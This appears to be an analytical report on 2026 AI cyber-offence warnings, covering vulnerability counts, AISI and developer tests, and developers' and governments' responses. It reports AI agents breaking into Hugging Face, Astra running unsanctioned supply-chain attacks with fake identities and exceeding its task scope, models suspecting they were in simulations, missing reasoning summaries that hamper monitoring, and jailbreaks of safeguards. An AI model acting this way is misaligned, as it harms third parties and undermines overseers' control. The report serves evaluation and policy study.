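|---|---|---|---|
| Published flaws, counted by CVE.ICU | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | Daily rate up about 2.3 times |
| Additions to the US list of exploited flaws | 224 | 324 by 27 November | Up 45% |
| Exploited flaws per month, counted by Google | 10.5 | 18, January to August | Up 71% |
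| Zero-days per month, counted by Google | 8 | 11, January to August | Up 38% |

The first row comes from Cornelißen (2026), *100.000 CVEs*, and the second from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), a small outlet's own count. The Google figures come from ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), whose headline gives the 71 per cent figure as "almost 100%".

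The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 published flaws by 13 November and believes that AI accounts for most of the increase. It credits only 442 of them, less than 0.5 per cent, to Anthropic, Cornelißen reports. Most of the increase therefore seems to have come from many people using many tools, though a company that used Mythos Preview on its own code may not have credited Anthropic.

VulnCheck also found that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of flaws, and that this share has stayed steady. At that rate, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws, or about 1,400 out of 100,222 compared with about 670 out of 48,150. Flaws found with AI may be slightly less dangerous than average. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that VulnCheck put the exploited share of these flaws at about 1 per cent in July. One possible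 reason is that defenders found many of them while looking through their own software.

Google's figures suggest that the growth in exploitation came from flaws that already had a fix or a public description. If Google's monthly total includes zero-days, attackers went from exploiting 2.5 of these known flaws a month to 7. Dontje and Younan warn that attackers can use AI to read a software update and work out which flaw it fixes. The numbers are small, but they fit that explanation better than the idea that AI is giving criminals a huge supply of secret flaws.

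None of these figures measures attacks directly. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (a different body from CAISI) keeps a list of exploited flaws that counts each flaw once, whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) also points out that the list lags behind attacks, because the agency waits for evidence before adding a flaw. Additions to the list were already rising before Mythos Preview existed. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) calculates that they rose 30 per cent from 2024 to 2025, so a rise of 37 per cent by the end of September was only slightly faster.

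Counts of exploits published online are even less useful. VulnCheck's staff review these exploits by hand, and Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake ones written by AI are now common whenever a flaw gets attention. The most common reason for rejecting a submission was that it contained no exploit code.

Reports from the agencies that handle attacks are better evidence, though they contain fewer numbers. In spring 2026 the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, a rate roughly steady since the previous October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (22 September 2026) said that software makers had been issuing updates at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

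Two months later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, affecting organisations in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency gave no figure, so the size of the rise cannot be compared with the growth in flaws or test scores.

There was some reason in September to call the spring warnings overblown, but that judgement was much harder to defend by late November. Five months is a short time for attackers to obtain a new kind of tool, learn to use it and get caught.

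### Which models the attackers used

The November rise doesn't directly confirm AISI's warnings about frontier models. The NCSC attributed it largely to attack software originally meant for security testing, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The best-known of these programs is Artex, which was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October. The programs can try many more things than a human attacker and run all night, but the NCSC said they exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave attackers no abilities they would typically lack.

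The phrase about resellers doesn't specify which models attackers used. Resellers sell unauthorised access to a company's closed models, which could be old and cheap or the very latest. Open models run on the attacker's own computers. The NCSC hasn't published how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access. None of the reports of the rise identifies an attack that used Mythos Preview or an Astra model with its safeguards off.

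Developers can see some misuse of their own models. Anthropic studied accounts that attackers had used up to March 2026 and recorded 13,873 actions, which covered 482 techniques and every stage of an attack. So attackers were already using leading closed models before AISI published its first warning about Mythos Preview. But developers can't see what people do with downloaded models, so their records will always make closed models look more important than they are.

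The dates do fit one part of the warnings, AISI's expectation that similar abilities would spread beyond the restricted model. Given the lag that AISI measured, open models would have reached the level of Mythos Preview between August and November, and the rise began in September. This is suggestive at best, because better attack software could have caused the same rise with weaker models. The NCSC described familiar attacks done faster, which fits that explanation better.

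The kind of victim matches AISI's April warning better. That warning was about small, weakly defended networks, and the NCSC found in November that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks therefore support the modest claim that AI agents make poorly defended organisations easier to attack, but they are not evidence about the hardened networks in AISI's December report.

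### When a warning prevents what it predicts

Suppose a warning correctly predicts that successful attacks will triple if everyone ignores it. If defenders heed it and stop two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the number of successful attacks stays the same, as it would have if the warning had been false.

The millennium bug is the familiar example. Companies and governments spent heavily in the late 1990s fixing software that stored years as two digits, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about whether the work was necessary. Critics reasonably point out that some countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few problems.

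Several things could explain the quiet summer of 2026. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, software makers were fixing flaws at record speed, and attackers may have been slow. The warnings may also have been exaggerated. GPT-5.5's uneventful launch only partly tests whether the restriction mattered, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and was weaker at building exploits than the partners' version of Mythos Preview.

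Counting successful attacks can't separate a heeded warning from a false one. Other evidence can:

| Evidence | If the warning was right and people heeded it | If the warning was false |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks, including those on decoy servers | Rise | Stay about the same |
| Successful attacks on organisations that prepared | Stay about the same | Stay about the same |
| Successful attacks on organisations that didn't | Rise | Stay about the same |
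| The model's attacks on old software without the fixes | Succeed | Mostly fail |

Counting attempted attacks is a useful way to check a warning, because defenders can block an attack without stopping anyone from trying it. Decoy servers, which researchers leave open to see who attacks them, are better still because nobody has improved their defences. The NCSC called the current attack programs "noisy", so attempts should be fairly easy to count. But a warning can encourage attackers to try a model they hadn't considered, and attempts would then rise partly because of the warning.

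Researchers can collect the evidence in the last row at any time by giving the model a version of a program from before the fix and seeing whether it builds a working attack. Benchmarks such as ExploitGym already run similar tests with old flaws. A working attack would show that the danger was real for anyone who hadn't updated, but not that a criminal would have attacked them.

The comparison between prepared and unprepared organisations is the most convincing, and some of the data for it is available. Rosendahl found that about a third of the flaws on the US list dated from 2025 or earlier, so attackers were still exploiting flaws that many organisations had had plenty of time to fix. Attackers also did this before AI could help them. Published figures don't show whether the gap between the two groups has widened since April, which is the important question.

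Insurers may be able to find out why the summer was quiet. Hinton notes that companies applying for cyber insurance often have to state how quickly they fix critical flaws, and the insurer later sees which of them make a claim. If claims rose sharply after the spring of 2026 among companies that fix flaws slowly but not among those that fix them quickly, the quiet summer would look much more like the result of good preparation than of a false alarm.

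## How developers respond

A developer usually learns of a dangerous test result before network defenders do, and it can do more in response because it controls the model. The table lists the developer's possible responses roughly from strongest to weakest, with a clear public case of each.

| Response | Public case | Whose tests were involved |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model to nobody | None documented | – |
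| Restricting who can use it | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Mainly Anthropic's own |
| Delaying release | GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI's own |
| Repairing safeguards | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI's |
| Changing a risk rating | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's own and Irregular's |
| Quoting the finding | GPT-6 Astra's system card | AISI's |
| Leaving it out | GPT-6 Astra's launch announcement | AISI's |
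| Disputing it | OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | METR's |

The most drastic responses on record followed tests that the companies ran themselves. This is probably partly because a developer has the model throughout training, while an institute like AISI may get it for only a few days, so the developer will often have found the most dangerous abilities already. An outside result that confirms those findings may strengthen the case for caution without any public record of its influence. The empty first row is also weak evidence, because a company that scrapped a model after a government test would have little reason to announce it.

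The dispute over o3 was mild and concerned how little time METR had for testing. Developers can also accept a finding but contest what it means. After AISI's July incident, OpenAI didn't deny what its model had done, but pointed out that the prompt hadn't specified how the agents could use the internet. A later AISI test of Astra suggested that the wording of the prompt matters a great deal.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

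When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it let only organisations that maintain important software use the model, and only for cybersecurity. In the system card, Anthropic explained that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, which would be as useful to attackers as to defenders.

Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to be unusually capable and, for the first time, spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. It gave them an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of the model.

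In the card, Anthropic attributes the decision to what it saw in "our testing". Outside groups, including government organisations, had also tested the model for risks involving hacking, loss of control, weapons and manipulation, and Anthropic wrote that it had included their results in its overall risk assessment. But Anthropic concluded in that assessment that catastrophic risks remained low, and according to a footnote, its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, didn't require the restriction. The card doesn't mention the government results when explaining the decision, though they may still have influenced it.

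The restriction was therefore voluntary even under Anthropic's own rules. Another developer with the same framework and results could have sold the model in April without breaking its commitments.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had in effect delayed public access. Defenders seem to have used the time, since by May the 21 organisations in Epoch AI's review were publishing serious flaws at more than three times their 2025 rate.

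A minister told the House of Lords that AISI had early access to Fable as well. This access gave the institute a chance to influence the June release, but doesn't show that the institute did so. Because the US government wasn't satisfied with the safeguards, it temporarily banned the export of both new models that month.

### How Astra got its rating and its release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. The evidence was only a few days old, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also promised to work with government agencies on testing the model.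 Those tests hadn't happened yet, so they can't have prompted the announcement.

"Cannot rule out" is a much easier standard to meet than "has reached". OpenAI tightened its security when it only suspected that its model was critical, and took more than three weeks after that to confirm it. If it had waited, its staff would have spent those weeks using the model under the old rules.

On 1 September OpenAI gave Astra the "Critical" rating and disclosed that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. It gave no original launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. An earlier security incident also disrupted the work. In July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it secured its systems. It held back larger training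 runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

The evidence for the rating came mainly from OpenAI's own staff. They had Astra, with up to 64 helper agents, attack widely used software in a laboratory. Human experts supervised for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra built a working attack on a web browser in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they gave Astra the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to build an attack on a hardened operating system.

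Irregular supplied the outside evidence. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest. On longer attack scenarios, the average success rate was 59 per cent for Astra and 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's system card names no government tester in its sections on hacking ability or jailbreaks. Four private organisations did the outside jailbreak testing. American agencies may also have tested Astra without the card mentioning it, because their framework is secret and its results don't have to appear in a system card. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* supported the rating, but not until December.

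OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing it, and to paying ChatGPT users over the next few days. The public version would review code for security flaws and fix them, but would refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is a working demonstration of an attack. In OpenAI's tests, the public version completed 2.4 per cent of requests for such exploits, while Astra completed 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders.

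Both figures describe the same model. Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview, while OpenAI sold Astra widely but restricted what most customers could do with it. OpenAI's approach lets many more people benefit, but it relies on safeguards and identity checks working every day against anyone willing to pay for a subscription.

### Repairs after government tests

Outside tests most clearly affect safeguards. For example, OpenAI issued a patch after AISI got past the safeguards on GPT-5.5. A summary of OpenAI's own account, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), describes outside evaluation as speeding up the company's security improvements. OpenAI also prepared special test configurations in response to AISI's results.

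Companies have a clear incentive to cooperate when testers look for gaps in a filter, because each gap reported is something specific to fix, usually in private and often without postponing the launch. If a tester reports that the model itself is too good at hacking, the company has fewer options, and most of them cost it sales.

A repair may stop the reported attack but leave a similar one open. Still, the repairs seem to add up, since AISI's testers now need much longer to find a general jailbreak. OpenAI also tries old attacks on new models, so reporting a weakness once can help protect later models. It found that the earlier jailbreaks it tried on Astra did no better than before, but its searches for new techniques still found more jailbreaks, which it then worked to block.

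Some reported problems take longer to resolve. AISI had planned to monitor its own tests using summaries of Astra's reasoning, but found that up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing on long simulated hacking runs. The system card includes this finding but doesn't report a fix in that passage.

### AISI's supply-chain test

In July, AISI's agents attempted a supply-chain attack on a real open-source project, which involves planting malicious code in software that other people build on so that it spreads to everyone who installs the software. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August. AISI then built a test for the same behaviour and ran it on Astra before the September launch.

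The test put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise designed to tempt it:

1. AISI gave the model a difficult task that earlier attempts had failed to solve.
2. The model noticed that it apparently had internet access, as if someone had left it on by accident.
3. Whenever the model ran a command or contacted someone, another language model made up the response, so nothing could reach a real network.
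4. AISI recorded whether the model attacked people or projects outside the task.

AISI switched off the filters that would normally block such attacks.

Astra carried out out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. It wrote malicious contributions to open-source projects, invented identities to deceive developers, and sometimes made honest contributions first to win their trust. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. The drop is far too large to be chance, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1.4 per cent.

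Clear instructions therefore made a large difference, which supports OpenAI's point about the July prompt. But this is only a partial excuse, because a human contractor wouldn't need a written rule against inventing colleagues to trick a stranger, and many customers will forget to write one.

Astra's reasoning also makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. In a group of runs that AISI picked as more likely to go wrong, the model always considered the limits of its task but often exceeded them. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81 per cent of cases. In 27 per cent, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, which it sometimes recognised as automated.

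The test's weakness is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and sometimes correctly spotted the simulation's mistakes. If the model attacks only when it correctly concludes that no real people are involved, the 12 per cent figure is weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet. AISI acknowledged this and was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI released the model. AISI also warned that another company's models had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated and then acted against real people.

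The rate can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because AISI chose conditions that would provoke it. In a separate test, AISI found no instance of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being told to.

### Where OpenAI put the finding

The system card reports AISI's result in detail, including the number of runs, the fake identities and the doubts about the simulation. It also reports other testers' findings fairly. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and saw much less deception than in GPT-5.6 Sol, but the card includes Apollo's view that this was not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

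But the AISI result appears in section 8.8 of a very long document. OpenAI's safety overview, published the same day, lists the seven "most important things to know" about the launch but omits AISI's finding. The third item is that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at "staying within its authorized scope". OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't mention the finding in its main text. It introduces the model as the world's smartest and best aligned, and highlights one of OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permitted limits 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

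Gooding objects in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the announcement left out independent findings that undercut this picture. The objection is accurate, although Gooding writes for Socket, which sells protection against supply-chain attacks and so benefits when people worry about them.

OpenAI could defend leaving AISI's result out of its announcement by saying that an announcement has to be short, that it linked to the full card, and that the result came with a serious caveat. The caveat is the best of these reasons, but it also applies to OpenAI's own test, in which Astra often reasoned about whether the task was intentionally impossible. Its perfect score may therefore also reflect a suspicion that it was being tested. If doubts about realism were enough to exclude AISI's result, OpenAI should have excluded its own as well.

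Both results can be correct. In OpenAI's test, the model's possible targets were two planted in the equipment around a hacking exercise, while in AISI's they were strangers on the internet. A model may learn to leave the test equipment alone but not other people. OpenAI warns in its card that its result is limited evidence about other tasks.

AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. The paper reported that Astra carried out these attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, a comparison missing from the card's account of the test. AISI may not have finished that comparison when OpenAI published the card. The comparison matters because OpenAI had presented Astra as an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol in this respect.

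*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) also gives a higher rate, more than twice the card's 12 per cent. AISI may have used different scenarios or counted more kinds of attack. The 29.2 per cent figure is close to the 32 per cent from AISI's October study. *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges Into Supply* (Gooding, 2026) describes fake accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and deceptive requests to add code to other people's projects.

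OpenAI's system card shows no public response to AISI's report. By 20 October its change log listed six changes, none of which concerned AISI's test. The last, dated 29 September, the day after the report, added an appendix about a new product. OpenAI may have replied to AISI privately. The card had already described one relevant protection, a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that goes outside the user's instructions. OpenAI admits that the monitor can miss bad behaviour and that harm may occur before it intervenes.

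### Whether warnings are advertising

Some critics called the restriction of Mythos Preview a publicity move, and people could say the same of Astra's "Critical" rating. A warning that a model can break into well-protected systems is also evidence to customers and investors that the model is extremely capable. That claim sounds more credible from a safety team than a sales team. A company therefore has a reason to welcome such warnings, and perhaps to exaggerate them.

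This explains some of OpenAI's choices. The opening of the launch announcement lists Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, alongside its results in mathematics. The system card says the score may be inflated, because Astra may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one that it recalled. According to the announcement, Astra scored 39 per cent on flaws disclosed after its training data ended. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the original test gives credit for partial progress. But the announcement puts the second score much further down, even though it is better evidence of how Astra handles unfamiliar flaws.

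Gooding reports that OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidising Daybreak for the defenders it had alarmed, starting with American organisations such as utilities and community banks. The subsidy could turn thousands of security teams into regular users.

The charge also fits what happened to the supply-chain finding. A report that a model is very good at hacking may attract customers, but few will buy a model because it deceives strangers. A company that treated warnings as advertising would promote the first kind of finding and play down the second, which is roughly what the developer did in its launch announcement. However, the developer also acknowledged there that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which seems unlikely to attract customers.

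Both companies' precautions weaken but do not refute the charge that they only wanted attention. Anthropic permanently kept Mythos Preview off general sale and took nine weeks to offer the public something similar. OpenAI paused work, paid for extra monitoring that it says uses significant computing power, and warned customers that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks. A company that only wanted attention could have issued the warning and skipped most of these steps. But scarcity can also make a product more desirable, and neither company has published what its caution cost.

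OpenAI's other ratings are better evidence that "Critical" is not mainly a boast, since a company using it as one would be tempted to use it often. On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and rated both one level below "Critical" for hacking. It also kept Astra below "Critical" for biology, and reported that Astra scored zero on a protein test where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6 per cent.

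The charge would look much weaker if a company gave an evaluator's report of bad behaviour as much space in a launch announcement as a perfect hacking score, or if it held back a model because a test had made it look unreliable, since that kind of warning doesn't advertise anything. OpenAI's two-week training pause in the summer comes close, because the Hugging Face break-in was embarrassing and the pause interrupted work on the company's next model. But OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked a real company, so it was responding to an accident rather than a warning.

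## How governments respond

Governments mostly have to persuade other people to change their networks, whereas a developer can change its own model. In 2026 they did this through open letters, regulators' letters, joint statements and blog posts, and they also spent some money on defence. Some of these responses cited an AISI test. Others came after a test but didn't mention it, and counting those too would credit AISI with more influence than anyone can demonstrate.

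A citation shows that officials knew of a finding and wanted readers to connect it with their advice, though they might have given the same advice anyway. Findings may also influence advice that doesn't cite them. The NCSC works closely with AISI, for example, so its officials probably know of results that they don't mention in public.

### The NCSC's reply to Zero Energy

AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The NCSC responded the same day with Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC must have had some notice, since it had reviewed the range's design and is unlikely to have written its advice in an afternoon.

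The post was more measured than its title and kept the most important limits on AISI's finding. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" but warned against reading it as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It added that defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks, which matters because nobody was monitoring AISI's simulated network.

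The NCSC also went further than AISI's test, which covered one simulated network. It judged it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, particularly those that don't meet Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, the NCSC's more demanding standard for important services. The extrapolation is reasonable, because a model that can take over a carefully configured network should be able to take over many carelessly configured ones. But "a proportion" could mean 2 per cent or 60 per cent, so a company can't learn much from it about its own risk.

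The NCSC gave technical teams three priorities, in this order:

1. Remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it. Patch what remains "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor it continuously for signs of a break-in.
2. Replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. Until then, assume that an intruder may already be inside them.
3. Strengthen the rest of the network with passkeys or multi-factor authentication, tested backups and rehearsed responses to incidents, and remove unsupported software.

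It is a little odd that the NCSC puts the outer edge of the network first, because the faulty router made Zero Energy poor evidence of how well the Astra models could get in from outside. The best argument for this order is that keeping an intruder out matters more if one with such a model will probably succeed once inside. AISI's finding supports the third priority at least as directly as the first.

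The NCSC also told organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It expected open models to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027, so a company that reviews its risks once a year may get only one review before then.

### How the advice changed after April

The NCSC's first response to Mythos Preview was more general. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, wrote to the Financial Times in mid-April urging organisations to raise their security baselines, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). On the NCSC's website, he predicted that frontier AI would make flaws easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reports that he thought the long-term effect could still be good if software suppliers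 used the same tools.

By mid-May the agency had also published the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), which told organisations to get ready for updates addressing "decades of technical debt", meaning old weaknesses that people had put off fixing.

In December the NCSC said what order to do the work in and set a much shorter deadline for updates. It asked organisations to install them within hours, though only on systems connected to the internet. Cyber Essentials, the scheme AISI had recommended in April, allows 14 days for critical updates. As the NCSC acknowledged, little else was new.

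A shorter deadline increases the risk of faulty patches, because a team that patches within hours has little time to check them. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote in September that a bad patch on a live system can take down a company's remote access and cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Some board members would see little difference between that and an attack, he wrote, as Martin reported. Another advantage of the NCSC's sequence is that taking systems off the internet first leaves fewer to patch this quickly.

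### Officials who cited AISI

On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the British government sent business leaders an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). The letter reported that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before. It did not mention that the simulated company in AISI's test was small and weakly defended, or that the model started inside the company's network.

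The ministers also simplified AISI's trend, writing that AISI believed frontier "capabilities" were doubling every four months. AISI's published estimate, from February, was that the length of hacking task models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI may have given ministers a newer figure, but the trade association techUK then told its members that the four-month claim was a finding from AISI's "latest report".

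These changes probably did little harm, because the ministers asked for things that most companies should do anyway. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, and companies to get Cyber Essentials certification, require it of suppliers, and sign up for the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which can alert them to possible attacks. That advice suits the weakly defended companies that AISI's warning was about. The missing conditions would matter more to a well-defended company deciding whether to spend more.

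Six days later Ofcom, the communications regulator, described the same test differently. In the letter *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) told operators of essential services that AISI had found the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws, then called this "a clear escalation" in the next sentence. The ministers' adverb fits AISI's figures better than "incrementally" does, because no earlier model had finished the simulated attack, although the average number of steps rose only from 16 to 22.

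Of the responses that cite AISI, Ofcom's letter comes closest to an instruction. The ministers could only ask, while Ofcom reminded operators of their existing security duties, said it expected them to take measures in line with the Cyber Assessment Framework, and promised to get in touch "to take stock of progress".

The Bank of England also used AISI's tests, but took longer. Its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, met on 26 June (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026*, 2026). The Bank found "a significant increase in the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational vulnerabilities" (quoted in AJ Bell, *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, includes AISI's testing among its evidence, according to a summary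 by the banks' trade body, UK Finance (2026).

The Bank of England's wording kept fairly close to what AISI measures. The Bank described models that could exploit flaws "at greater scale and over multiple stages", as quoted in MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026), and AISI's cyber ranges test such multi-stage attacks. In its *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, the Bank cites AISI's report on GPT-5.5 in a footnote and explains that models had improved mainly in the length and complexity of the software tasks they could complete. This paraphrase is better than the one in the ministers' letter because it specifies which ability had grown.

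### Warnings that named no test

The year's most widely quoted government warning came on 22 June, when the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both cyber attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They cited no evidence and named no model, evaluator or test.

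The statement gives advice but lacks the finding, test conditions and limit included in the earlier definition of a capability warning. It is also hard to check, because the agencies didn't define the transformation they expected. Three months later, Martin wrote that the nature of that transformation "remains unclear". The agencies may have had classified evidence, and a statement that names a model soon looks dated. But a sceptical finance director who asked why the budget should rise would have found more evidence in AISI's April report.

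The agencies' advice was sound. They told leaders to disconnect systems that don't need outside access, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access controls and rehearse for incidents, and admitted that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent". The NCSC's three priorities in December overlap almost entirely with this advice. Zero Energy therefore seems to have changed the urgency of the NCSC's advice more than its content.

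Financial authorities had commented before the Bank's July reports, without citing AISI. In April, after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, suggested that the company may have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". His remark, in The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), was about the company's product. Hillier, who chairs the Commons Treasury Committee, meanwhile criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under the rules for critical suppliers to the financial system by the end of 2026.

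On 15 May the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury said in a joint statement that current models' hacking abilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and lower cost. The statement names no test, but in the copy published by the payments consultancy Neopay, *FCA, Bank of England and Treasury joint statement on frontier AI models*, the words "The cyber capabilities" link to an outside page. AISI had published no claim that broad, and had limited its April finding to weakly defended networks.

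In their joint statement, the Bank, FCA and Treasury asked firms to find and fix flaws faster, monitor their suppliers and consider automated defences. They referred firms to the NCSC's guides for details, including the one on the patch wave, according to RegAlert's *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026). According to a footnote, the statement wasn't intended to introduce new expectations. In its July report, the Bank then told firms to act on the statement, so two official documents in two months did not change the formal requirements. UK Finance noted an upcoming consultation on managing cyber risk, which could lead to new requirements.

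New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre relied on the developer's account of Mythos Preview. Its *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* attributes to Anthropic the claim that the model can turn unknown flaws into working attacks. The agency's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* advises senior leaders to ask their security teams questions such as whether the organisation has a programme for managing flaws and whether it needs to change.

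On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" under which nations would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office published the call as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants the compact to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, and he plans to pursue it during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. His stated worry was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. That is a forecast, and Zero Energy doesn't test for it. Burnham made the call a day before AISI published its report, so he can't have been responding to the published version, though he may have known the result.

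On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled attackers had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning is based on attacks already under way, so it doesn't depend on model tests.

| Authority in 2026 | Evidence given |
|---|---|
| UK ministers, 15 April | AISI's test of Mythos Preview |
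| Ofcom, 21 April | AISI's test of Mythos Preview |
| Bank of England, July | AISI's testing |
| NCSC, 1 December | AISI's Zero Energy results |
| Bank's governor, April | Anthropic's launch |
| New Zealand's NCSC | Anthropic's claims |
| FCA, Bank and Treasury, 15 May | No test named in the text |
| Five Eyes agencies, 22 June | None |
| Burnham, 30 November | A forecast about self-improving AI |
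| FBI, 5 December | Attacks under way |

In the responses covered here, only British authorities cite AISI. A joint statement that Britain signed with its closest allies did not mention AISI's tests, even though Britain was paying for them.

### When an uncertain warning is worth acting on

An organisation that receives one of these warnings has to decide whether to spend money on preventing a harm that may never come. A fruit grower faces the same problem when frost is possible, and weather forecasters have a simple rule for it. If protection costs *C*, the loss it would prevent is *L*, and the probability of harm is *p*, then doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average. Protection is worth buying when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

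Suppose a company can protect itself for £20,000 a year and a successful attack would cost it £1 million (both figures are invented). It should buy the protection if the chance of such an attack that year is above 2 per cent. At 1 per cent, the expected loss is £10,000, half the price of the protection. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is £50,000, so the protection saves the company £30,000 on average.

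Under this rule, a warning with no new advice can still be useful. If this company raises its risk estimate from 1 per cent to 3 per cent because of AISI's report, it should buy protection that it was right to refuse before. A company that already put its risk at 5 per cent should have bought the protection without the report, while one that puts it at 0.1 per cent can triple its estimate and still be right to refuse it.

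Estimating *p* is hard because a capability test doesn't measure it. An attack also depends on access, intent and defences, so GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on Zero Energy doesn't mean that a company with a similar network faces a 100 per cent risk. No published figure covers all of these factors. However, the company only needs to judge whether its average estimate is above 2 per cent. If it considers 0.5 per cent and 10 per cent equally plausible, the average is 5.25 per cent and it should act, although that average is only as reliable as the two guesses.

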